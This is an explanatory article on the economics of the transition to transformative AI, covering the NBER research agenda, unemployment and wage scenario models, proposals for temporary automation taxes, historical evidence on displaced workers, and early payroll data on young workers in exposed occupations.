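# Transition dynamics: managing the economic adjustment to transformative AI

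## The transition question in the research agenda

In economics, transition dynamics are the path an economy follows between two long-run states, including how fast and in what order output, wages and employment change, and what people lose on the way. In the study of AI, the term covers the shift from today's jobs, firms and public institutions to those of an economy in which machines do much of the mental work. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists this shift as the last of nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford, Anton Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and Ajay Agrawal teaches at the University of Toronto. They released the agenda through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in September 2025,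 and a version followed in November 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine read mostly by computer scientists.

The research agenda defines transformative AI by its effect on total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. AI is transformative if it raises productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive who writes about technology. If the historical average were 1 percent a year, productivity would double in about 70 years at that rate, about 23 years at 3 percent, and about 14 years at 5 percent.

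This definition is based on results rather than test scores. A system that could do any office job would not count if licensing rules kept it out of offices. Anything that slows the rollout therefore also postpones the date at which AI becomes "transformative". The disruption can start before that date, because firms can lay people off well before any effect appears in the productivity statistics.

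### From a shared theme to the ninth challenge

The transition first entered the research agenda as a dimension of other challenges, not as a separate one. After a workshop at Asilomar, California, in March 2024, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal drafted sixteen questions in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, under eight headings (they announced nine) ranging from economic growth to meaning and well-being. They gave the transition only a short passage that applied to all the headings, warning that important measures might change quickly and unevenly, and might even move in one direction and then reverse.

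They were also using a looser definition of transformative AI at that stage, which they took from Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It required a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, in a much shorter time. One of the stricter benchmarks they collected was annual output growth of 30 percent, roughly ten times the industrial-age average. The threshold they chose in 2025 is much lower, so the transition would come sooner under it.

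By 2025 the list had grown to 21 numbered questions, which *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画* (himaginary, 2025), a post on a Japanese economics blog, reproduces in full. Only the last two come under "Transition Dynamics", but the separate heading probably matters. A theorist can work out the growth rate of a fully automated economy without mentioning how it gets there, and as long as the transition was treated as a dimension of every topic, no one in particular had to study it.

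### What the agenda asks

AI systems improve within months, but they are of limited use without trained staff, reorganised firms, new equipment and suitable rules, which take years to put in place. Economists call these complementary factors. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal ask how this "speed mismatch" affects the rollout of transformative AI, and how to minimise adjustment costs, meaning the output, income and time lost while workers, firms and institutions adapt.

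Electricity is the usual precedent. Manufacturers began to switch to it in the 1890s, but it overtook steam only around 1920, according to an account by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that draws on work by the economists Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe. Factory owners had learned a great deal about steam and water power and were reluctant to throw that knowledge away. The same concern recurs in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), from a study that Brynjolfsson co-chaired. The report lists missing complements, bottlenecks and time lags among the factors that stand between progress in AI and national productivity.

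The mismatch can do harm in two opposite ways. Where AI achieves little without new complements, firms have to wait for them and the economy loses potential output, though the wait gives workers time to adjust. Where AI can take over a job more or less as it stands, little prevents rapid layoffs, while new jobs still depend on slow processes such as training workers and founding firms. The draft mentions the extreme case of an AI system that can do everything a remote worker can, which an employer could put into an existing post with hardly any reorganisation. How much of the economy resembles the electrification of factories and how much resembles the remote worker is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about the transition is over this question.

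The research agenda also includes the question of how societies can prepare for crises during the transition, such as sudden mass unemployment, system failures and conflicts. According to the draft, existing safety nets assume that work is the main source of income, and pensions and health benefits depend on people's jobs or pay. Mass layoffs would increase claims on these programmes and, where wage taxes fund them, reduce their revenue at the same time.

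Wladawsky-Berger's summary includes one more question under this heading, about how retraining subsidies, "adaptive regulatory sandboxes" and organisational-innovation grants can hold down the total cost of adjustment. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets firms try out a product under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. The grants would help firms redesign the way they work. The three instruments target different complementary factors, namely skills, rules and organisation, and all of them work by speeding up the slow side of the mismatch. None provides income to displaced workers, who have lost jobs because their work is no longer in demand. The agenda covers income support outside this ninth challenge, in a question about social safety nets under the heading of income distribution.

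### Why a good destination does not settle the route

A forecast that AI will have made nearly everyone richer by 2050 would not answer any of these questions. Most long-run arguments for optimism depend on workers moving from shrinking occupations to growing ones. This reallocation takes time and has limited capacity.

Suppose a hypothetical country can retrain 100,000 people a year, and a million people will lose their jobs to automation and need retraining. If the losses are spread over ten years, nobody has to wait. If they all come within two years, 800,000 people are still waiting at the end of the second year, and the last of them will wait eight more years. The number of jobs lost and the final level of automation are the same in both cases.

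*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) formally models this mechanism. Displaced workers enter a retraining pipeline with finite capacity, and when adoption outpaces that capacity, some become discouraged and leave the labour force permanently. Two economies with the same long-run level of automation can therefore differ in welfare solely because of adoption speed. The result depends on capacity staying fixed, but a government that anticipated the displacement could in principle expand it. The agenda's question about preparation is more or less a question about expanding capacity in advance.

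Permanent exit also means that the transition can change the long-run outcome. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal allow for this in the draft's conclusion, which describes several possible equilibria, some prosperous and broadly fair, others with mass unemployment and social instability. On that view, it is a mistake to assume that the long run will be the same however the transition goes.

Economic statistics may also mislead people during the transition. Brynjolfsson and the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a pattern they named the productivity J-curve. When firms adopt a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, they first spend time and money on reorganisation and training. National accounts mostly don't count the result as output. If a firm of 100 people that makes 100 units assigns ten employees to redesign its work, output drops to 90 with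 the same payroll. Measured productivity falls by a tenth, even though the firm is building something valuable. When the redesign succeeds and output reaches 120, measured productivity rises sharply. Plotted over time, the line dips and then climbs, like a J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had already examined the gap between high hopes for AI and weak productivity figures in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019). More recently, Imas suggested in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the economy may be on the downward part of the curve, where tasks without AI help can even take longer while the surrounding workflow stays the same. The idea is plausible, but at this stage a technology that will eventually raise productivity can produce the same disappointing numbers as one that never will. This matters for policy because the agenda's own threshold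 for transformative AI is a productivity figure. A government that waited for official statistics to confirm its arrival might wait through the years when the adjustment was hardest.

### What speed does to unemployment

A simple formula shows where speed enters. Each month some share of employed people lose or leave their jobs and become unemployed (the separation rate, *s*), and some share of unemployed people find work (the job-finding rate, *f*). If *u* is the unemployment rate, the monthly flow into unemployment is *s*(1 − *u*) and the flow out is *fu*. The rate stops moving when the two are equal, which gives

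*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

With a monthly separation rate of 0.92 percent and a monthly job-finding rate of 23 percent, unemployment settles at about 3.8 percent, the level of a strong American labour market. If the job-finding rate halves to 11.5 percent, unemployment settles at about 7.4 percent. People lose jobs at the same rate as before, but they take almost nine months on average to find a new one, up from a little over four. About four fifths of the rise in unemployment comes within the first year.

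Doubling the separation rate would also produce 7.4 percent unemployment, since only the ratio of the two rates matters. But twice as many people would pass through unemployment, and each spell would be as short as before. The headline unemployment rate is the same in both situations, though they call for different remedies.

Suppose AI causes a one-time displacement of an additional 10 percent of workers. If this is spread over ten years, it adds about 0.08 percentage points to the monthly separation rate, and unemployment runs at about 4.2 percent. If it happens over two years, it adds about 0.42 points, and unemployment runs at about 5.5 percent, but for only a fifth as long. If people keep finding work at the old rate, the total time spent out of work is about the same on either schedule.

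A faster transition does more damage only if it lowers the job-finding rate, and there are good reasons to expect that it would. People displaced together compete for the same openings and training places, and many need to change occupation, which takes longer than moving to another employer in the same trade. If the job-finding rate halves during the two-year rush, unemployment rises toward about 10.4 percent, and the extra time out of work in those two years is roughly four times as great. These figures are steady-state approximations based on invented shocks, not forecasts, but they show that the job-finding rate is the number to watch.

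The formula leaves out some of the losses. It counts only people who have jobs or are looking for them, so a worker who gives up looking is no longer counted, which lowers the unemployment rate. The permanent exits in Levy Yeyati's model are losses of this kind. The formula also leaves out lower pay in a worker's next job.

### "We Must Act Now"

The agenda's three authors and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, organised a four-sentence public statement, published on 13 July 2026. Its signatories hold that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. They list large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economic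 effects of such AI and to set up "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would push it towards complementing people.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the organisers' announcement, reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed by the day of release, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later the count was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. They also include former officials such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

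Axios attributed this breadth to a text that the organisers had kept "tight and vague", which is a fair description. The technology site Silicon Canals noted that the text did not forecast net employment, give a timetable for AI capabilities or estimate who would get the gains. Its four sentences also do not show whether the signatories want more retraining, different taxes or slower deployment. Krugman and Cowen would probably not both have signed a text that settled such questions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, read the text more kindly, as a demand for the means to see clearly from people who admit that they cannot yet do so.

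John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and he was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (Basharzad, 2026), written for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, makes a similar argument. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who signed, takes the opposite view. He wrote on X that the current focus on artificial general intelligence is in effect "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", and that steering AI must therefore come first.

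Cochrane and Acemoglu disagree about whether anyone should steer which AI gets built. How to help workers and firms adjust to whatever does get built is a separate question, and someone who rejects steering can still want a working system of retraining and unemployment insurance. The steam engine is a weaker precedent for this adjustment than Cochrane suggests. Korinek said in the Stanford announcement that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas "AI may give us only a few years". If he is right, a programme that takes five years to set up has to begin before anyone can be sure it is needed; otherwise, governments have time to watch and respond.

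## What economic models say about unemployment, wages and the pace of automation

The harm a short transition would do depends on how much work AI takes over, how fast pay falls and how easily people move to other jobs. These factors affect one another, so economists use models to estimate their combined effect. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues simulate the US economy month by month to 2030.

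The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see AI. One of the paper's inputs comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The framework itself is mostly standard labour economics.

### From lost tasks to lost jobs

The model divides workers into two groups. The first works in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62 percent of American workers. The second includes electricians, cooks and drivers. AI directly affects only the first group's work.

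Take the middle one of three scenarios, "substantial change". By 2030 AI can do 30 percent of the economy's tasks, and people use it for 40 percent of those, so AI has a part in 12 percent of all work. In three quarters of these cases it does the task alone, and in the rest it helps a worker. For every four tasks that AI takes over, one new task for cognitive workers appears. To a first approximation, employment outside the cognitive occupations then has to grow by

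(1 − *ρ*)*ψx* + (1 − *σ*)(1 − *ψ*)*xa*

Here *x* is the share of work done with AI (0.12), *ψ* is the part of that work AI does alone (0.75), and *ρ* is the number of new tasks per automated task (0.25). The log productivity gain on each task is *a* (0.45), and *σ* measures how strongly demand for a task responds when it gets cheaper (0.5). The first term is the work that passes from people to machines, minus the new tasks. The second is the time saved by workers whom AI helps, minus the extra work that lower prices create. The terms sum to about 0.074. The other occupations need roughly 7.4 percent more workers, which equals about 4.5 percent of cognitive workers because the other occupations are the smaller group.

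Automating office work can create work for builders. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a non-technical companion to the paper, gives the example of faster designs and permits, which let more construction projects go ahead.

In the model, firms lay off workers because pay for cognitive work is slow to fall to the level at which they would keep everyone. Half of the gap between actual pay and that level remains after a year. While pay is too high, firms want fewer workers, so they stop replacing those who quit and, if that isn't enough, lay off the remaining surplus.

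Laid-off workers look for jobs in both groups, but Korinek and colleagues estimate from survey data for normal times that searching in the other group is only 17 percent as effective as searching in one's own. They lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because many people would be searching at once for jobs that other employers had not yet created. Even now, only about 10 percent of managers and professionals who find work after unemployment move to the other group, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers. In the unemployment formula, layoffs raise the separation rate, and less effective search lowers the job-finding rate.

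### Three scenarios for 2030

| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wage, relative to the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, relative to the no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
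| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Total unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

These scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. When they ran the model with American adults' expectations from a large survey, the median results were close to the substantial scenario.

Only the extreme scenario meets the research agenda's definition of transformative AI, which requires a threefold increase in productivity growth. Productivity grows by 7.3 percent a year in the extreme scenario and 2.3 percent in the substantial scenario, compared with 1 percent without AI. The unemployment rate in the substantial scenario would be considered good in most decades. In the extreme scenario it is 11.9 percent, above the peak of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

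In the extreme scenario, AI does two and a half times as much work as in the other, but unemployment rises about ten times as much. Speed is only part of the reason, because Korinek and colleagues also assume for the extreme scenario that AI works alone in nine cases out of ten, that no new cognitive tasks appear, and that changing occupation is twice as hard.

All three scenarios start from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026, and nearly all the differences between them appear after 2027, so labour statistics that show little disruption today are consistent with any of the three.

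### Whether the winners could compensate the losers

Without AI, labour would receive 60 percent of GDP, and cognitive workers would receive 62.4 percent of that, or 37.4 percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario, their combined pay falls by 31 percent because fewer of them have jobs and the jobs pay less. This loss equals about 11.6 percent of no-AI GDP (0.31 × 37.4), while the economy as a whole gains 32.4 percent, nearly three times as much. A transfer that made up the whole loss would cost about 9 percent of the scenario's larger GDP.

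That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues note that transfers on this scale in response to technological change are unprecedented. Total labour income hardly changes in the scenario. The money would have to come from owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher, or from workers in other occupations, whose pay is a third higher.

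Growth from AI cannot always make up for workers' losses. When AI takes over work that used to cost $100 in wages, workers lose the whole $100, however little the employer saves. With the extreme scenario's productivity gains, AI does that work for about $45, which leaves a saving of $55 to share out. With the substantial scenario's gains, it costs about $64, so the saving is only $36.

Korinek and colleagues work out a case of this kind in a footnote. They combine the AI capability, adoption and productivity gains of the substantial scenario with the automation share, lack of new tasks and slow job search of the extreme scenario, and they make capital scarce. All of these settings are within the range the paper considers. GDP ends up 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain. This is arguably the more worrying case politically,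 because the winners would have very little of the gain left after paying compensation.

### Two numbers that decide who bears the cost

Economists disagree about how rigid wages are, and projections of pay and unemployment depend heavily on this assumption. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive workers' pay adjusts fully every month, it ends up 42 percent below the no-AI path, with 2.6 percent of these workers unemployed. If their pay takes about seven years to close half the gap, it ends up 2.8 percent above that path, with 24 percent unemployed.

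Evidence on how readily wages adjust is mixed. Employers rarely cut the pay of people they keep, while the pay of new hires moves almost one for one with productivity. Korinek and colleagues chose a value for wage flexibility between these two cases, reasoning that wages fall faster when a shock is large, visible and permanent. Low unemployment among office workers would not prove that AI hadn't harmed them, because it could have lowered their pay.

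The other number is the elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage by which the stock of machines, buildings and computers grows when the price of renting them rises by 1 percent. AI raises the demand for capital. If investors can quickly build more, competition holds down the return and most of the gain goes to wages. Otherwise, owners of existing capital can charge more for it. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.2 percent below the no-AI path with an elasticity of 1, 9.7 percent above it with the paper's value of 3, and 30.1 percent above if capital is available without limit at the usual return.

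A value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. Korinek and colleagues defend it by noting that much of the capital is computing equipment, which the world market finances and which takes a year or two to build. Shortages of chips or electricity would lower both this value and wages.

### What the scenarios leave out

Displaced workers who change occupation in the model immediately earn the going wage in their new occupation, with no penalty for lost experience. Managers and construction workers start from the same wage, so in the extreme scenario a laid-off manager who becomes a construction worker earns about 50% more than a manager who kept the job, which few people would expect. The model also doesn't allow people to leave the labour force, whereas Levy Yeyati's does.

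The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which matters because it assumes displaced workers will move into physical work. It leaves out government responses too. According to Anthropic, some of the economists who reviewed a draft doubted that the occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

Adoption follows smooth curves in all three scenarios. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, gives a reason why job losses might come suddenly instead. In its main example, a firm is most productive with 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 workers, where *c* measures how well they coordinate. The best size is six workers at a human level of 0.75 and about 16 at 0.9, and it grows without limit as *c* approaches 1. Copies of one AI model might approach that level because they can hand over complete working files and share a single objective.

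Imas and colleagues conclude from their assumptions that human employment changes gradually as long as AI displaces people inside mixed firms, but can drop suddenly once all-AI firms outcompete human ones. They consider current AI systems fairly poor at coordinating.

### If workers stop spending

The scenario model's most serious omission is probably demand, since it assumes that everything the economy can produce is sold. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) drops this assumption. Each firm saves money by replacing workers, but when many firms do so at once, wage income falls. Total spending then falls too, because owners of capital spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. Firms whose margins shrink automate more, which lowers wage income again.

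Chen writes the share of GDP that households consume as *cs* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*), where *s* is the labour share and *c* the part of wage income that workers spend. With an illustrative *c* of 0.8, a fall in the labour share from 60 to 45.2 percent, as in the extreme scenario, lowers consumption from 56 to 47 percent of GDP. But GDP is a third larger, so the amount consumed still rises by about 11 percent. The remaining output grows from 44 to 70 percent of no-AI GDP, and investors, governments or foreigners have to buy it. A boom in data centres might absorb a good part of it, though the scenario model also leaves out that source of demand. If nobody buys the output, firms will not produce it, and much of the projected gain in GDP will not occur.

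Two features of the American economy could make a shortfall worse. The top fifth of earners account for 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending, and they hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI. They also have mortgages, and the payments stay the same when their income falls. In Chen's example, a borrower whose income is one and a half times their debt payments has a 2 percent chance of defaulting within a year. A permanent 20 percent loss of income raises that chance to 18 percent.

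The spiral depends on firms responding to weak sales with more automation. Some would, to cut costs, but weak sales are also a reason to put off investment of any kind, including in AI. Chen lists several other things that could stop it:

- New tasks for people appear fast enough to replace the lost ones.
- The government transfers income to people who will spend it.
- Competition turns lower costs into lower prices, so that wages buy more. This helps less with housing and health care, where AI may cut costs little.
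- Firms adopt AI slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

Chen also derives a speed of AI progress above which the spiral becomes explosive. This threshold is best ignored because stronger displacement makes the economy more stable in the proof's formula, while Chen concludes in the text that it makes the economy less stable. The paper is more useful as a stress test, which is what Chen calls it.

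### The case for slowing automation for a time

If the speed of adoption strongly affects the damage, a government might want to slow adoption. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue for doing so on grounds of efficiency alone. A worker who loses a job to automation typically earns less for some years, then partly recovers after moving to other work. Borrowing would help the worker through the years of low earnings, but banks seldom lend against income from a job that someone has not found yet. A dollar now is therefore worth much more to that worker than a dollar in five years.

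Firms weigh present against future profits at the market interest rate. They automate too fast because they ignore that workers lose income when they can least afford to. Slowing automation moves some of those workers' income from later years to earlier ones. This argument holds even for a government with no interest in reducing inequality.

To estimate the size of the effect, Beraja and Zorzi fitted a model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. In the model, the best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to between 6.5 and 7 percent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway, instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.8 percent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain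 is 0.2 percent.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, derive a similar policy from distributional concerns. In their model, the optimal tax is higher when automation lowers wages more, when the affected workers need money more, and when more of them are still stuck in the old jobs. The tax is temporary because it helps nobody once all these workers have moved or retired. For routine jobs after 1985, they compute a starting rate of 7 to 16 percent, depending on how well households can borrow and share risks. In the lowest case, the rate falls to 2.5 percent by 2010.

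When workers can save, the best policy is to delay almost all automation for four or five years. This gives people time to build up savings and change jobs before their wages fall. Announcing the technology in advance and committing to a later, gradual rollout would have the same effect.

Lehr and Restrepo distinguish taxing automation from slowing technological progress, which their results do not support. A small tax prevents only the uses of a machine that are barely profitable, so society loses almost nothing, and the tax raises revenue. Slower progress also makes the valuable uses worse and raises no revenue. When they made the technology in their model advance half as fast, welfare fell by 0.42 percent, even with no tax in place. On these results, a government worried about displacement should target the adoption of AI rather than its invention. The model does not address concerns about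 AI safety.

### Objections to a tax on automation

Delaying automation hurts people who did nothing to cause the disruption, including future workers. The net benefit of a tax on automation is only 0.2 percent, so a modest harm missing from the model could cancel that benefit. Lehr and Restrepo leave out, for instance, what firms learn from each other's use of a new technology, which would be a reason to subsidise it. A tax also weakens workers' incentive to leave a declining occupation, and when Lehr and Restrepo include this effect, the tax has to end sooner.

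A government that could identify displaced workers and pay them directly would not need the tax. Both pairs of economists accept this, and justify the tax on the grounds that identifying and paying those workers is difficult. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the government would have to pay about $19,000 per person in wage supplements to give the average affected worker the same benefit as the tax.

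Other work points towards lower taxes on capital during the transition. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* finds that workers themselves would do best if the government cut both capital taxes and transfers until the transition ended, although they would gain only 0.7 percent. This fits with the scenario model, where plentiful capital turns productivity into wages. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, however, argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that American taxes already favour capital over labour and have pushed automation beyond the desirable level. If they are right, a government could start by removing capital's tax advantage. Beraja and Zorzi similarly note that their own result may call only for a temporary cut in subsidies, as in South Korea, where the government reduced tax credits for automation.

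Defining automation is harder for AI than for industrial robots. Both models of gradual adoption apply only to technology that replaces labour, but the same AI system can draft a contract alone or help a lawyer draft it. Korinek and colleagues cite figures in which about half of conversations with Claude on the consumer service, and three quarters of those through the developer interface, look like automation. A tax on AI spending would fall on uses that assist workers as well as those that replace them. Beraja and Zorzi suggest severance pay or higher payroll taxes after layoffs instead, so that officials would not have to classify software. But firms could avoid the charge by not hiring, and Chen expects a hiring freeze to be the first sign of displacement.

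Another problem is that the taxed firms in both models face no competition from foreign firms that automate freely. Call centres and software companies can move work abroad more easily than hospitals or town halls can, so their employees might lose their jobs despite the tax. Lehr and Restrepo's formulas also justify temporary tariffs on imports that displace workers, but customs officers cannot inspect services delivered over the internet.

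The calculations are also based on a disruption that took decades. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains from slowing automation when the wage gap between occupations widened faster than it did in their data, so the case for a tax would probably be stronger in a transition like the extreme scenario. But a tax that takes ten years to reach its peak would come too late for a disruption that unfolds in under four years.

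## What past displacement and current labour data show

Economists have followed displaced workers through earnings records for more than thirty years and have found large pay losses that fade slowly. Few displaced workers earn the going wage from the first day in a new job, although laid-off office workers who change occupation do in the scenario model of Korinek and colleagues.

### What a lost job costs

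Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan set the pattern for this research in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993). Using Pennsylvania earnings records from the 1970s and 1980s, they compared people who left an employer during a mass layoff, after at least six years there, with similar workers who kept their jobs. The displaced workers' pay began to slip about three years before they left, fell steeply at the layoff and only partly recovered. Five years after leaving, they still earned about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have.

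The loss also depends on the state of the labour market. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), added up the earnings that men with at least three years' service lost over the two decades after a mass layoff, giving less weight to later years. The total was 1.4 years of previous pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. This is probably the best direct evidence that each displaced worker loses more when many are displaced at once. A recession is an imperfect stand-in for AI, though, because most employers start hiring again when it ends.

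Many of the Pennsylvania workers came from heavy industry, where long service and union contracts had raised their pay above what other employers would offer. Office workers may have less of this premium to lose. But while an accountant whose employer fails can normally take the same skills to another firm, the next employer won't pay for them either if AI has made those skills cheap everywhere.

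### Telephone operators and factory towns

The closest historical match for that second problem is the automation of telephone operators' work. At the start of the twentieth century, operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T converted over half of its network to mechanical switching in the 1920s and 1930s, and most of these jobs disappeared. Cities switched at different times, and *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) uses this variation to compare young women in cities that had automated with those in cities that had not.

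Later cohorts of young women were just as likely to work as earlier ones. Clerical and service jobs, some of them new kinds of work, made up for the lost switchboard jobs. But women already working as operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work a decade later, Feigenbaum and Gross found by tracing them from one census to the next.

Chinese import competition hit whole regions rather than one occupation. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets by how much each had depended on industries in which Chinese imports later surged. American demand could have driven some of those imports, so they isolated the part that also showed up in other rich countries. For every additional $1,000 of imports per worker, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points.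 Their 2021 follow-up found that employment rates in the affected areas were still depressed in 2019, although the surge had levelled off around 2010.

With Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, they followed individual workers in *Places versus People* (2025). The number of jobs in the affected areas more than recovered after 2010. But the new jobs, often in low-wage services, went mostly to young adults and immigrants starting their first American job. Few former factory workers took these jobs, and fewer people than before moved away from the affected areas.

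In both episodes the economy adjusted mainly through new workers taking new kinds of jobs, while those who lost out remained worse off. Turnover limits the speed of this adjustment. If a career lasts forty years, retirement and entry replace about 2.5 percent of the workforce a year. At that rate, an office occupation could shrink by an eighth in five years without anyone having to change occupation. A faster decline would require the kind of mid-career moves that went badly for operators and factory workers.

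Neither case is enough to predict how office workers would fare. Automating telephone exchanges removed one occupation while other office work was expanding, so the next cohort could find other office jobs. AI could affect many clerical and professional jobs at the same time. It would also raise domestic productivity, and the damage would be less concentrated in small towns with one main employer.

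### How quickly firms take up AI

Inventors developed mechanical telephone switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) recount in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. The company completed the change nearly a century after the invention. Operators had once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and the rest of the business had developed around the way they worked.

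Factories were similarly slow to replace steam with electricity. Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Owners at first put a large electric motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the plant around the flow of materials, but many waited to do this until the old building wore out.

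The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 percent in early August 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to roughly 17 percent around the end of that year, so some of the growth comes from the new wording. These figures also count every business equally, whatever its size, so they are a poor guide to how many workers AI reaches.

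At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. It adds that adoption probably remains below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the comparison with the computer because computers were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. They cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They argue that better models have little effect until developers build dependable products and organisations change their routines, which takes decades, particularly where mistakes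 are dangerous.

AI could spread faster because it needs no new buildings. It runs on computers that offices already own, and updates reach every customer at once. New firms can organise themselves around it from the start, and AI can do some of the work of fitting itself into old systems. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor have a point that hours of use are a better measure than numbers of users. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in highly exposed occupations for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93 percent of these workers had used one by late 2024, but only 28 percent did so daily. The survey predates most of the AI agents that carry out whole assignments, and slow diffusion is least certain for those agents.

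### Young workers in exposed occupations

If AI is already displacing people, the effect should appear first in occupations whose tasks AI does well. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for this effect in payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American employers. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms with continuous records from January 2021 to June 2026. The study ranks occupations by how much a language model could speed up their tasks and divides them into five groups.

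Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment across all ages grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, compared with average growth of about 6 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

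Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell because employers hired fewer replacements, even though these workers left or lost their jobs less often than before. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to delegate whole tasks, and base pay has hardly diverged. The burden therefore falls on young people trying to enter these jobs, whereas the automation of telephone exchanges hurt existing operators and later cohorts found other work.

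### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Critics soon offered other causes. Fortune (2026) lists interest rates, which Google economists favoured, as well as over-hiring by technology firms, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these by comparing young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed groups, using firms with records since 2018:

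| Adjustment | Gap in growth, most against least exposed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work, from job postings | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three together | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. This test is weaker than it looks, because the sensitivity data predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods. The timing is more persuasive, since the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

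Over-hiring doesn't explain much of it either. The pattern remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations or technology firms. Exposed occupations did boom in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, which more than reversed the boom and left them about 17 points below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

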